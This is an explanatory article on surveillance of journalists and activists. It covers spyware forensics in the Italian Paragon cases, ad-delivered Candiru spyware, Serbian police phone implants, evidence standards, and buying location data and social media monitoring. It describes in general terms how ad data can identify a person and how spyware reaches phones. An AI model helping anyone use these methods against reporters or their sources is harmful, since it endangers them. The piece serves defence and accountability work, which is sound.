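# AI-enabled surveillance of journalists, activists and critics of technology

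## Who is watched, by whom, and where AI is used

AI-enabled surveillance of journalists, activists and critics of technology is the use of artificial intelligence to find, follow or profile people because of what they publish, organise or oppose. Governments do most of it, with tools and data that private companies sell them. Police tapped reporters' telephones long before AI was available, but AI adds systems that can pick a face out of a crowd. It also adds language models, which can classify, translate and summarise text, so a small office can get through material that once needed a large one. A "critic of technology" is anyone who publicly opposes or scrutinises a technology or its makers, such as a resident fighting a data centre, a watchdog group or a researcher who studies spyware.

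### Targeted and bulk surveillance

Targeted surveillance means watching a person or group chosen in advance, while bulk surveillance means collecting data on a whole population and choosing people from it afterwards.

Commercial spyware, software sold to governments that secretly takes data from a phone or computer, is used for targeted surveillance because an operator has to choose each device. Russia's SORM system also makes bulk surveillance possible. Russian law requires telecoms companies to install monitoring equipment that the security services run from their own terminals. Officers need a warrant but do not have to show it to the company, and its staff cannot tell whose line is being monitored, according to Recorded Future's *State Digital Surveillance Risk Landscape*, a survey by a firm that sells intelligence on security threats. Officers can use the equipment to follow a single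 reporter or to search communications across a whole city. AI makes the most difference in bulk surveillance, which produces far more material than officers can read.

### Watchers and watched

The watcher is usually a state body, such as an intelligence service, a police force or an army. Contractors often do the technical work. Files leaked in 2024 from I-SOON, a Chinese security contractor, listed password-cracking platforms and social media tools it supplied to public security clients. Spyware vendors such as NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, sell to many governments, and data brokers sell records they first gathered for advertisers. Some governments also recruit the public. Iran's police vetted volunteers who could report unveiled women through a phone app, giving the time, place and car number plate.

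The people being watched are reporters, activists, lawyers, opposition politicians and those who talk to them. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, told a 2025 meeting of investigative journalists that reporters are main targets and are targeted repeatedly, including in democracies (Global Investigative Journalism Network, *Making Tech Surveillance a Reporting Beat*). *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), published by the research group Freedom House, reports that US federal agencies recently carried out extensive monitoring of online activists who were mobilising against immigration enforcement in Minnesota.

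Transnational repression is a state's pursuit of its critics abroad, and the UN human rights office includes acts by the state's proxies. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026), a study for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, surveys AI's role in it. The study describes governments that threaten relatives at home to silence an exile, and face recognition that could match one photograph from a foreign demonstration against a state database. It helps explain the methods but is a poor guide to how often they are used. Harrison and Wisniak call it exploratory, mix real cases with hypothetical ones, and found no example involving AI for some methods, partly because technology companies disclose so little.

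In April 2026 the International Federation of Journalists (IFJ) released *Global Surveillance of Journalists*, written by the engineer Samar Al Halal. She interviewed security experts, forensic analysts and journalists, and drew on technical documents and on verified investigations from 2021 to 2025. According to Kashmir Times' *‘Who the Hell Wants to Talk to Me After This’*, Al Halal sorts the surveillance methods into four layers: commercial spyware; low-cost methods such as phishing emails, fake online friends and bribed telecoms engineers; weaknesses in the telephone network; and the pooling of all this data into profiles of whole newsrooms. Because the study starts from cases already uncovered, it can show how the methods combine but not what share of reporters is under surveillance.

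### Four steps, followed through one case

Surveillance of a person has four steps: collecting data, identifying the people in it, analysing it, and acting on the result. In an invented example, a reporter named Ruth Dekker covers a data centre that a minister badly wants built. Residents are protesting at the site, someone in the ministry is leaking documents to her, and the minister has asked the security service to identify the source.

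**Collecting.** The service can infect Dekker's phone with spyware, perhaps through a zero-click attack, which needs no action from her. Such spyware has mostly been ordinary software that exploits a flaw in the phone's programs and sends her files out. Harrison and Wisniak note that AI is not currently a fundamental component of the spyware Pegasus. The service can also demand her call records, or set up a fake mobile phone mast near the protest and log every phone that connects.

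Another route is to buy advertising data, the location and device records that apps and ad exchanges collect and sell. Nicolas Baudoux of the Belgian newspaper L'Echo used a US broker's free sample, which covered only two weeks of 2025, to find out where a colleague had been, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026). None of these routes requires AI, but people increasingly use AI to help build the tools. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, reported in September 2026 that state-linked bodies, their contractors and spyware vendors had used Claude to build and run surveillance, as *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) recounts.

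The service then has to match its records to names, often by simply looking them up. Recorded Future reports that about 160 countries require an identity card or passport to register a SIM card. A phone logged at the protest can therefore lead to a name.

Face matching, by contrast, uses AI. The software compares each face in the footage with a watchlist of people to look for. It sometimes flags the wrong person. Its false positive rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom it flags. This rate can differ between groups. The campaign group Human Rights Myanmar has relayed concerns that the army's systems, trained mainly on pictures of ethnic Bamar men, misidentify women and minorities more often. In Dekker's case, the software matches a man who stood beside her at the site to a ministry staff photograph. He may be her source, or a neighbour who looks like an official.

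Deanonymisation, which is finding the real person behind an anonymous account or record, belongs to this step too.

**Analysing.** AI is used most at this stage. A program could rank ministry staff by how often their phones were near Dekker's, while a language model could read her articles and the protesters' posts and draft a note naming two likely sources. Real systems do parts of this. According to Harrison and Wisniak, Egypt deployed an AI system that scanned Facebook, YouTube and other platforms for 26 topics, including calls for illegal demonstrations. *Global IFJ study exposes worldwide systemic surveillance of journalists*, an IFJ statement republished by the Serbian journalists' association NUNS, describes AI dashboards that link calls, messages, locations and online activity. In May 2026 the security blog NetAskari found a demonstration version of a Chinese police dashboard for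 tracking foreigners, with foreign journalists in its sample data. The demonstration was not connected to live data, so it is better evidence of the capabilities police want than of those they already have.

It is harder to establish what intelligence agencies do at this step. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that their AI can likely map relationships and pick out targets, and adds that almost all of this happens in secret. The finding is heavily qualified with the words "likely" and "appear".

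The authorities then act on what they have learned. Officers question both officials, the ministry suspends one, and Dekker's other contacts stop answering her calls. People decide and do most of this. In Belarus, the authorities broadcast journalists' intercepted calls on state television to discredit them, which did not require AI.

AI's role in acting against the people being watched is smaller and less well documented. One established use is forging video of critics. Harrison and Wisniak also describe AI agents that would score dissidents and recommend whom to target first, but they present this as a risk and give no case. The IFJ goes further, stating that AI systems in Gaza and Ukraine combine telecoms and drone feeds to identify and track journalists. Kashmir Times's example from war is the Reuters cameraman Issam Abdallah. An Israeli tank strike killed him in Lebanon in October 2023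 after drones, a helicopter and five watchtowers had kept him in view for over 75 minutes, but nothing in the account shows that AI was involved.

### Four grades of evidence

Claims about surveillance rest on very different kinds of proof, and it helps to sort them into four grades, roughly from strongest to weakest.

1. A forensic trace is a record left on a device or network that shows an attack or infection. In February 2026 Amnesty International reported such evidence that Predator spyware had targeted the Angolan journalist Teixeira Cândido.
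2. An official document or court finding can be a contract, a tender, a customs record, a ministry's statement or a judgment.
3. A report by a technology provider comes from a company that saw the activity on its own systems. It may be a published account, like Anthropic's, or a threat notification, a warning to a user who appears to have been a target. WhatsApp sent about 90 of these in January 2025 over spyware made by the Israeli firm Paragon.
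4. Inference from circumstances covers everything that fits surveillance without directly showing it. After protests in Turkey in March 2025, police arrested several demonstrators the morning after they had marched. Recorded Future judges that face recognition "likely" identified them. Informers or phone records could have done so too.

The ranking is rough because the grades cover different kinds of proof. A forensic trace proves an attack but seldom identifies the attacker, since vendors sell the same product to several governments. A contract proves the purchase but doesn't identify the victim. One Kazakh case needs two grades. Customs data show that local firms imported phone-unlocking equipment made by the Israeli company Cellebrite, and a justice ministry centre confirmed using it, but the claim that the authorities used it on a particular activist's phone in 2026 remains an inference.

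Providers see things that nobody else can, and outsiders can rarely check what they report. Such evidence is easy to count twice. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) discusses several cases of repressive states using language models, all taken from Anthropic's report. Independent checks can strengthen a provider's evidence. After WhatsApp's warnings, Citizen Lab examined phones in Italy and confirmed three targets.

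Careless wording also inflates the count of infected journalists. Kashmir Times writes that investigators in 2021 found Pegasus "on the devices of" at least 180 journalists. Blueprint for Free Speech's *New research paints a bleak picture of industrial-scale surveillance threats*, summarising the same IFJ study, describes the 180 as "selected for targeting". The second wording is safer because selection shows that somebody took an interest in a phone, but only examining the phone can show that it was infected.

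A lack of forensic traces is weak evidence that no surveillance took place. Public records contain few forensic findings from Pakistan, which Al Halal attributes to the near-total lack of laboratories that could help reporters there. AI use is even harder to establish because a face match or a purchase of location data leaves nothing on the target's phone. Evidence of it usually has to come from documents, providers or inference.

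### When surveillance is lawful

Human rights law permits surveillance only if it has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. In a 2022 resolution quoted by Recorded Future, the UN General Assembly called for a legal framework that is "publicly accessible, clear, precise, comprehensive and non-discriminatory". The surveillance must also be necessary for a purpose named in that law, take the least intrusive form that will serve it, and be proportionate in scope to the interest it protects. Bulk collection is hard to reconcile with the last two requirements. The UN human rights office found in 2018 that laws forcing telecoms companies to store everybody's traffic data go beyond what is necessary and proportionate. In Dekker's case, infecting her phone would be hard to justify even if a clear statute allowed the security service to investigate leaks. The ministry could first check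 who had opened the documents, and infecting the phone would expose all her sources in order to find one.

### How many countries do this

The best recent estimate comes from Recorded Future, which used data from 2024 to 2026 to rate 193 countries on what their agencies can do, what they have done and who oversees them. It put six countries at very high risk (Belarus, China, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia) and 25 at high risk. In all 31, it found governments suppressing opposition, activism or critical reporting. Another 55 countries have simpler tools and use them against dissent. The firm does not give a total, but these groups add up to 86 countries, about 45% of those rated.

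The figure of 31 is firmer than the figure of 86. According to one passage, the 55 governments "frequently" turn their tools on dissent, but according to another, their purposes only "may include" monitoring critics. The rating is also a commercial product built to warn business travellers, and only customers can see the country files behind it, so outsiders cannot check most of the scores. The figure of 86 could also be too low, because a government with a fair overall record may still target particular critics. Such cases have surfaced in lower-risk countries, including Italy, where the three confirmed Paragon targets were.

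Other counts cover only commercial spyware. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in April 2026 that about 100 countries had bought it. The centre's earlier figure was more than 80, based on classified intelligence and industry, academic and open sources, according to The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. Some of these buyers may use the spyware only against criminals. Recorded Future's own investigations between 2024 and 2026 found evidence of two spyware products, Predator and Candiru, in at least 16 countries. That number is far smaller, but the evidence for it is much stronger. Freedom House's data cannot establish the total, because it paused its coverage of 34 countries and now assesses 38, as Vesteinsson explains. The figure of 86 covers governments that use digital surveillance of any kind against critics, and Recorded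 Future gives no separate figure for those that use AI to do it.

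## Checking whether a phone was infected with spyware

Suppose Apple sends Ruth Dekker a threat notification. Her editor will want to know whether the attack on her iPhone worked, whose spyware it was and which government was using it. Investigators usually preserve the phone first, then extract its logs and compare them with traces of known spyware. If they find a match, they try to link it to a vendor and then to a customer.

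A group of Italian cases involving Graphite, spyware made by Paragon, illustrates every step of the process. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* (June 2025) gives the fullest account of the forensic work.

### A warning or a suspicion

In January 2025 WhatsApp warned Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the Italian news site Fanpage.it, that he was a target of Paragon's spyware. On 29 April Apple warned a group of iPhone users that they had been targeted with spyware. Two journalists in the group asked Citizen Lab to examine their devices. One was Ciro Pellegrino, who heads Fanpage.it's Naples newsroom, and the other was a prominent European journalist who has remained anonymous.

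WhatsApp's warning named Paragon, while Apple's mentioned advanced spyware without naming it. Both are good evidence that somebody tried to infect the phone. *Targeting Democracy* (2026), a Citizen Lab report on Serbia, calls Apple's notifications "high-confidence indicators" that commercial spyware such as Pegasus was aimed at a person. Apple sent one to Rade Bajić, a prosecutor when he investigated official corruption in a failed Belgrade project. His notification doesn't establish that the attack succeeded or who was behind it.

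The lack of a warning is much weaker evidence than a warning, because a company can warn only about attacks it can detect. According to Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025), an associate of the Italian targets received a warning from Apple in November 2024 but never received one from WhatsApp. Warnings can also come late. The associate's iPhone showed signs of an attempted infection from June 2024, five months before Apple wrote to him, and the anonymous journalist's phone had been infected almost three months before Apple's message.

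The owner also can't rely on noticing something odd. Citizen Lab believes the infection of the anonymous journalist's phone would have been invisible to the journalist. A hot battery or strange text message may be a reason to have a phone examined, but a phone that works normally could still be infected.

Investigators are sometimes the first to suspect an infection. For *Hooking Candiru*, a July 2021 report on the Israeli spyware vendor Candiru, Citizen Lab researchers searched internet traffic data and found a computer that seemed to be communicating with the company's spyware. They then contacted the computer's owner, a politically active person in Western Europe.

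### Preserving the phone and extracting its logs

Wiping a phone or throwing it away is a natural reaction to a warning, but it destroys the evidence. In the Candiru case, the researchers arranged for a complete copy of the computer's hard drive and recovered the spyware from it. Recovering the spyware is the best outcome for investigators because they can then analyze the program.

Analysts can seldom find the spyware itself on a phone, because phone makers restrict access to most of the storage and because spyware often runs only in memory, so a restart removes it. They usually have to look for traces it left in a backup and in diagnostic files, which record such things as programs that ran or crashed, network connections and accounts that contacted the phone.

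The phone overwrites old entries in these records, and some spyware deletes its own traces. Software updates can also erase evidence. The phone security firm iVerify reported in October 2025 that iOS 26 overwrote a shutdown log in which analysts had found signs of Pegasus and Predator. Dekker should therefore have the logs copied first and install the update straight afterwards, because delaying it for weeks would leave the phone open to another attack.

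The reporter also has to decide who may see the copy of her phone. A full backup contains her sources' messages, so she and the laboratory should agree beforehand on what the laboratory will extract, where it will keep the files and when it will delete them.

Nobody yet knows whether the phone was infected. The investigators should record the dates the logs cover, because logs that begin in March cannot rule out an infection in January.

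### Comparing the logs with known traces

Analysts next search the logs for traces they have already linked to a particular spyware product. One such trace is contact with a server to which the spyware sends data. Servers running the same software tend to respond to connections in the same recognisable way, which researchers call a fingerprint.

The anonymous journalist's phone made a series of requests to a server that at the time matched Citizen Lab's fingerprint for Graphite. The phone's logs also contained an iMessage account, active around the same dates, which the analysts called ATTACKER1. They concluded that someone used this account to deliver Graphite through a zero-click attack, and that the phone was infected in January and early February 2025.

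Pellegrino's iPhone contained the same iMessage account. The analysts reported no contact between his phone and the server, so the account is the link between the two cases. They concluded from it with high confidence that he was targeted with Graphite. They did not call him infected, a term Citizen Lab uses only when forensic analysis has confirmed that an attempted infection succeeded.

On Android phones the analysts looked for a different trace, which they named BIGPRETZEL. They found it on the phones of Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, who both work with a group that rescues migrants at sea. In the Italian Android cases the operators had loaded the spyware into WhatsApp and other apps.

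| Person | Warning from | What Citizen Lab found on the device | What this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous European journalist | Apple | Contact with a Graphite server, and the ATTACKER1 account | Infected in January and early February 2025 |
| Ciro Pellegrino | Apple | The ATTACKER1 account | Targeted |
| Luca Casarini | WhatsApp | BIGPRETZEL on seven dates between 22 December 2024 and 31 January 2025 | Infected |
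| Giuseppe Caccia | WhatsApp | BIGPRETZEL on 23 December 2024 | Infected |
| David Yambio | Apple | A different trace, with no vendor identified | Targeted with unidentified spyware |
| Francesco Cancellato | WhatsApp | Nothing by June 2025 | Targeted, on WhatsApp's evidence |

A match is only as reliable as the earlier research that linked the trace to the product. If Citizen Lab had been wrong about the fingerprint, it would have been wrong about the anonymous journalist too. Customers rarely confirm forensic findings like these, but there is such a confirmation for the Android trace. In June 2025 COPASIR, the Italian parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, acknowledged that the government had used Graphite against Casarini and Caccia, the two men on whose phones the analysts had found BIGPRETZEL. The confirmation covers only two cases, and the iPhone evidence has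 had no equivalent test, but I would give the confirmation considerable weight.

Confirming an infection does not by itself show what the operator took. Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (2026) describes how someone infected the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a former member of the European Parliament, with Pegasus. At the time, he sat on the Parliament's PEGA committee, which investigated Pegasus and other spyware in Europe. The researchers say the attackers "could have had access" to confidential documents and the committee's deliberations. Pegasus gave them that opportunity, but showing that they copied a particular document would take further evidence. Even the possibility is serious for an inquiry into spyware, because witnesses who spoke to the committee in confidence cannot know whether the attackers learned what they said.

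### Why a clean result does not clear a phone

Citizen Lab examined Cancellato's Android phone after WhatsApp's warning and found no trace of Graphite. The analysts said at the time that this did not rule out an infection. Android keeps logs only sporadically, so the phone might never have recorded the relevant ones, or it might have overwritten them. In June 2025 the analysts still had no evidence of infection from the phone.

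Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026) reports that prosecutors confirmed in March 2026 that Cancellato's phone had been hacked. Anyone who took the first examination to mean the phone was clean would have been wrong for about a year. The announcement describes the prosecutors' finding as validating Citizen Lab's own forensic analysis. But the only evidence against Paragon that Citizen Lab had listed in Cancellato's case in June 2025 was WhatsApp's warning, so it seems fairer to say that the prosecutors confirmed the warning.

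A clean result can do little to lower the chance that a phone is infected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 out of 100 people who receive such a warning have infected phones, and that an examination detects half of all infections. It will find 40 infected phones and miss 40. The 20 people whose phones were never infected will also get a clean result, so 40 of the 60 people with clean results will have infected phones. For them, the chance of infection has fallen only from 80% to about 67%. Nobody knows the real rates, and a better examination would make a clean result more reliable, but a strong warning should clearly outweigh a clean result from a weak test.

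A check can also miss new spyware, because analysts compare a phone's logs with known traces, and a product that no one has studied may not match any of them. On Yambio's iPhone, analysts recognised signs of an attack but could not attribute it to anyone.

An honest examiner who finds nothing would therefore write something like "we found no known traces in logs covering 3 March to 20 April". An editor should be wary of any claim that the phone is clean. If Dekker has received a notification from Apple and the examiner then finds no known traces, she should still assume that the attacker may have read her messages, and tell her source.

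### From the vendor to the customer

The traces in Italy led to Paragon, but it was harder to work out which of its customers was responsible. Citizen Lab argues that each customer of a spyware vendor normally has its own servers and accounts. If Paragon followed this practice, only one customer would have used ATTACKER1, so the same customer targeted both Pellegrino and the anonymous journalist, but this doesn't show which customer it was.

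The choice of targets is another clue to who was responsible. Citizen Lab thinks the targeting of two close colleagues, Cancellato and Pellegrino, suggests an effort against Fanpage.it. An agency interested in Italian journalists is quite likely Italian, but foreign governments are interested in them too.

The government's own admission answered the question for Casarini and Caccia, but COPASIR said it could not determine who had targeted Cancellato. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that Paragon had offered to help investigate his case and Italy had refused. The department that coordinates Italy's intelligence services confirmed the refusal, saying that accepting would have exposed its activities to Paragon. COPASIR said it had instead queried Paragon's databases directly, which it considered equivalent.

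This dispute shows that an inquiry may find the answer in records of who was targeted, which a vendor or its customer can hold. A court or parliamentary committee may be able to obtain those records when a forensic laboratory can't. It should ask for them early, before anyone deletes them, and say exactly what it searched, since a records search can also miss things. After the prosecutors' announcement, John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab asked why earlier official investigations had produced "no confirmation" of the hack. Citizen Lab's notice about the prosecutors' finding does not identify the customer either.

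The number of known targets has grown. Citizen Lab lists Francesco Nicodemo, a communications executive and political adviser, as the fifth confirmed target in Italy.

The same difficulty arose in Serbia with a different vendor. Citizen Lab and the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, found with high confidence that someone had hacked Vladan Đokić with Pegasus in 2026. Đokić is the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the student protest movement. Earlier that year, investigators had found at least 14 other targets of advanced spyware, including protesters, activists and members of opposition parties. SHARE noted that the attacks coincided with the run-up to local elections on 29 March. The targets and timing suggest that the customer had an interest in Serbian politics, but this evidence is circumstantial and much weaker than the evidence that Đokić's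 phone was infected.

### Spyware delivered by advertisements

The iMessage attack needed an account that could send something to the journalist's phone. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* (October 2026) reported the first public confirmation of commercial spyware delivered through targeted advertisements, which requires no message and no click.

Most advertisements on websites and in apps are sold in automatic auctions that take a fraction of a second. When Dekker opens a news site, the auction sends potential buyers details of her device, including identifiers, its internet address and sometimes its precise location. A buyer who already knows her identifier can bid to show an advertisement to her alone. That advertisement can include code that her browser or app runs automatically.

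The browser normally keeps such code away from the rest of the phone, so the attacker needs a flaw in the phone's software that lets the code break out. The main defences either stop the advertisement's code from running or remove flaws it could use.

Discover-Tech, an Israeli firm that presented itself as an ordinary advertising business, bought the advertisements. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) reports no evidence that it did any legitimate advertising. *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) explains that Discover-Tech avoided giving malicious code, or links to it, to the companies that displayed its advertisements. Screening the advertisements themselves would probably not have caught the malicious code.

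Much of the evidence came from outside the infected devices. Al Jazeera gave the researchers its network logs, which repeatedly showed a device contacting Discover-Tech's domains, then a Candiru server that vetted the device, and then a server that sends commands to Candiru's spyware. The researchers also recovered a Windows file from one compromised device that contained the addresses of Candiru's servers. A newsroom that keeps its network logs may therefore be able to find an attack after the phone's records are gone.

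The researchers were also lucky, because a more careful company than Discover-Tech would have left much less evidence. In *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack*, Rijo (2026) reports that Discover-Tech had left nearly four billion bidding records on a server that anyone could read. Rijo separates what the researchers documented, such as these records and the network logs, from what they inferred, such as the claim that Discover-Tech was a front for espionage.

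Sources disagree about what the figure of 45 counts. EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) states that attackers targeted at least 45 Al Jazeera devices in 2024 and 2025, and that this is not a count of confirmed infections. CBC News, quoted in Heer's *How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware* (2026), wrote that all 45 were infected. Smalley reported 45 journalists instead of 45 devices, although one person may well have a phone and a laptop. It is safest to say that at least 45 devices were targeted and that some of them were infected, which Citizen Lab concludes with high confidence.

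Far more people saw Discover-Tech's advertisements than were hacked through them. The researchers found that the advertisements had directed millions of devices to Candiru's servers, probably for tracking and reconnaissance. They also found the advertisements displayed on NATO networks and, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Zero-click spyware uses ads to target reporters*, on the networks of media organisations in at least eight countries. A record that one of these advertisements appeared on someone's phone is a reason to examine the phone, but it doesn't show that the phone was infected.

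Earlier signs of this technique included leaked documents from Intellexa, the company behind Predator. According to CyberInsider, they described a system called Aladdin that would infect a phone when its owner merely viewed an advertisement. Recorded Future (2025) identified two advertising companies that might have ties to it. But a sales document can describe a product that doesn't work. The Al Jazeera logs are the first public proof that someone has used the technique successfully. Budington and Klosowski (2026) point out in *Lessons Learned From 'AdFection' and What To Do Next* that malicious advertisements and zero-click attacks are both old, but combining them is new.

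Criminals have also started infecting phones through advertisements. Sabin (2026), in *Hackers are turning web browsing into a spyware trap*, reports that scrolling past a football advertisement on Instagram was enough to infect the iPhone of an employee at a financial institution. The attackers stole login details and searched for cryptocurrency. If a reporter's phone is infected through an advertisement, the infection is therefore no longer good evidence, by itself, that a government was interested in her.

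### When the police have the phone

All of these attacks were carried out remotely. If officers can take the phone away for an hour, they have simpler options. They can use an extraction tool to unlock it and copy its contents. They can also install spyware before returning it, which lets them see what the owner does next.

*A Digital Prison*, a report Amnesty International published in December 2024, describes how Serbian authorities unlocked phones and installed spyware on them. Police stopped the journalist Slaviša Milanov in February 2024 and took his phone while he was at the station. When he got it back, he noticed that some settings had changed. Amnesty's analysts found that someone had unlocked it with a Cellebrite tool and then installed NoviSpy, previously unknown Android spyware. They also found NoviSpy on activists' phones. The police and the BIA, Serbia's security agency, rejected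 the report.

The contrast with Italy is greatest in the evidence of who was responsible, which is much stronger in Milanov's case than anything that connects ATTACKER1 with a particular government. Milanov knew when the phone left his hands and who had it, so the analysts could compare the times in the logs with the hours it spent in police custody. One sample of NoviSpy was also configured to connect to internet addresses associated with the BIA.

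Security services in other countries have also exploited physical access to phones. The Hacker News reported in December 2024 that Russia's FSB had secretly installed spyware on the phone of a detained programmer, whom it accused of donating money to Ukraine. The spyware could track his location and record his calls and keystrokes. In January 2026, after a multi-year investigation, Citizen Lab found that Jordan's security services had used Cellebrite products on the devices of civil society members.

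Anyone whose phone has been in custody should write down when officers took it and returned it, whether it was switched on and whether they asked for the passcode. The owner should then have it examined before using it again. An examination may show that officers unlocked the phone, but that does not make extracting its data unlawful, because they may have had a warrant.

### Whether AI played a part

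None of the published findings in these cases shows AI being used in the attack or to sort stolen data. Discover-Tech's platform profiled huge numbers of devices automatically, but matching identifiers in a database doesn't require AI.

I wouldn't conclude that the operators did without AI. A phone's logs may record that data went to a server, but they won't show what happened to it there. If an agency gave a language model Pellegrino's messages and asked for a list of his sources, his iPhone would look the same as if an officer had read them. Similarly, an attack that exploits a software flaw leaves the same traces whether the flaw was found with AI's help or by an engineer alone.

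### Defences and their limits

**Updates.** An update stops attacks that depend on the flaws it repairs. Apple confirmed that iOS 18.3.1 blocked the iMessage attack on the two journalists. But the anonymous journalist's phone was infected while running iOS 18.2.1, before Apple released the repair on 10 February 2025. The attack used a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has repaired it. Google's *Buying Spying* attributes half of the known zero-day attacks on Google products and Android devices to spyware vendors.

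Updating a phone still helps because it forces the spyware vendor to find or buy another flaw, which is expensive. Malwarebytes' *Leaks show Intellexa burning zero-days to keep Predator spyware running* describes Intellexa repeatedly finding or buying new flaws. Updating does more against criminals, who often rely on older flaws. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) traced a criminal operation with more than 480 advertising domains that infected iPhones after a single tap, but only those running vulnerable versions of iOS.

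Lockdown Mode, which Apple introduced in 2022, is an optional setting that switches off features attackers often use. Among other things, it blocks most types of message attachment and some web technologies, which leaves attackers less software to find flaws in. It therefore has some chance of stopping a zero-day attack, which an update cannot do.

The best public evidence for Lockdown Mode dates from April 2023, when Citizen Lab reported that some people using it had received warnings during an attempted Pegasus attack. Citizen Lab had not seen this attack succeed against any phone with the setting on. That is encouraging, but it concerns one attack, and Citizen Lab would not have counted a successful infection that left no trace. The setting also has drawbacks for reporters, since some websites work badly and documents sent by strangers may not arrive.

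Google's counterpart, Advanced Protection, came with Android 16 in 2025. It blocks the installation of apps from unknown sources and adds protection against flaws in how programs use memory. Google also designed an intrusion log for it, which stores encrypted records off the phone so that spyware cannot easily erase them. Such a log might have settled Cancellato's case much sooner. There is less public evidence that Advanced Protection has stopped a spyware attack, partly because it is newer. Anglano reviewed phone spyware and the protections against it, and found that attackers frequently get past such defences through software flaws or risky behaviour by users.

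Doctorow (2026), in *Israeli ad-tech company was a delivery system for "mercenary spyware"*, argues that everyone should block every advertisement sold through automatic auctions. The case is strong for reporters, because an advertisement that never loads can't run its code, even when the flaw it would have used is unknown. TechCrunch, quoted by Heer in *Government Spyware Is Another Reason to Use an Ad Blocker*, likewise says that blockers can stop such malware before it reaches the browser.

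This argument rests on how the attack works, and no one has published a comparison of infection rates with and without a blocker. A browser blocker also doesn't stop advertisements inside other apps, which is where the Instagram case began. Filtering a newsroom's whole network covers more, but only until the reporter leaves the building and her phone switches to mobile data. No advertisement blocker would have helped Pellegrino, whose attacker used iMessage.

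## Tracing the purchase of social media monitoring and location data

A security service can learn where Ruth Dekker goes without hacking her phone, by buying her location data from a data broker. It can also pay for software that monitors what she and the protesters post. Since neither purchase leaves a trace on her phone, most of the evidence is paperwork held by the buyer and the seller.

### Following the paperwork

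Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) shows how investigators trace purchases of Webloc, a tool that uses advertising data to show where phones have been. The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies developed Webloc, and the American firm Penlink has sold it since the two merged in 2023.

In the United States, procurement records and press reports identified customers including the military, several city police forces and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. El Salvador's police appeared in a leaked technical proposal from EyeTech Solutions, a Mexican reseller. Searching only for the developer's name can miss sales made through resellers. The journalist Szabolcs Panyi established from documents and anonymous sources that Hungary's domestic intelligence had used Webloc since at least 2022, and Citizen Lab checked some of the documents.

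Records requests worked less well. Citizen Lab sent 96 of them to authorities in 14 countries and to six EU bodies. Europol confirmed that it held information about Webloc but refused to release it. Five British police forces said they held none, and 39 would neither confirm nor deny holding any. Those 39 responses are poor evidence of whether the forces are customers, because a force may respond that way as a matter of policy.

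A contract proves only that an agency had the capabilities it covers. Penlink sells Webloc, which provides location data, as an add-on to its social media monitoring product, Tangles. Customers need a separate licence for Webloc, so a Tangles contract alone doesn't show that the agency can see location data.

Proving that a tool was used against a particular person requires a record of that use. Police in Tucson, Arizona, described in an internal report how they used Webloc to find the home and workplace of a man and his partner. An internal Department of Homeland Security (DHS) report published by Senator Ron Wyden shows that the department used Tangles to compile dossiers on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland in 2020.

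Sales and training material is weaker evidence. A leaked Cobwebs manual from 2020 used activists, protesters and a journalist as examples of people to monitor. It shows what the company expected customers to want, but not that any customer monitored that journalist. If the agency keeps an audit log of which officer searched for whom, that would usually be the most useful document.

### What monitoring products do

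Open-source monitoring means gathering and analysing what people publish openly. Citizen Lab found that Tangles covers large social networks, Telegram groups, the dating app Tinder and the payment service Venmo. An officer can start a search with a name, a phone number or a keyword. The table lists the main functions of such products, and Tangles has the first four.

| Function | What it does | Does it need AI? |
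|---|---|---|
| Keyword alert | Notifies an officer when a post contains chosen words | No |
| Profile, or "target card" | Puts a person's accounts, posts, contacts and events on one page | No, though AI can help match accounts |
| Network map | Links people who share friends, groups or workplaces | No, counting the links is enough |
| Image search | Recognises faces, objects and landmarks in photographs | Yes |
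| Risk score | Ranks people or posts by how dangerous they supposedly are | Sometimes, since a simple points system also works |
| Written summary | Drafts an account of what someone has posted | Usually a language model |

Penlink markets Tangles as AI-powered, but that could refer to any of these functions, so a buyer's technical specification is more informative than the brochure. Penlink also sells CoAnalyst, which it says uses generative AI, though general-purpose language models can now do much of this work without a specialised product.

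Risk scores need the most scrutiny because they can direct officers to people nobody had suspected. Suppose an agency scans 50,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to people who support a terrorist group. The software finds 90 of them and has a false positive rate of 2%, so it also flags 998 of the other 49,900. Only about 8% of the people it flags support the group. These numbers are invented, but any search for something rare has this problem. Officers could remove most of the errors by carefully checking the flagged accounts by hand, provided they agree on what counts as support.

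### From advertising data to a record of movements

Location data leaves a phone by two main routes. Many apps contain ready-made code from other companies, called a software development kit, which can pass the phone's location to a broker. The other is the advertising auction, in which bidders receive details about the device. A company can collect these details without winning the auction, Arielle Garcia of the watchdog Check My Ads told the Committee to Protect Journalists.

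A typical record contains a time, a location and an advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone across apps. It doesn't contain a name, but the owner's name is usually easy to find from a few weeks of records. The owner probably lives where the phone is at night and works where it is during the working day. The Salvadoran proposal recommends this method to analysts and adds that the names of Wi-Fi networks can reveal surnames. Some companies also sell data that matches identifiers to names.

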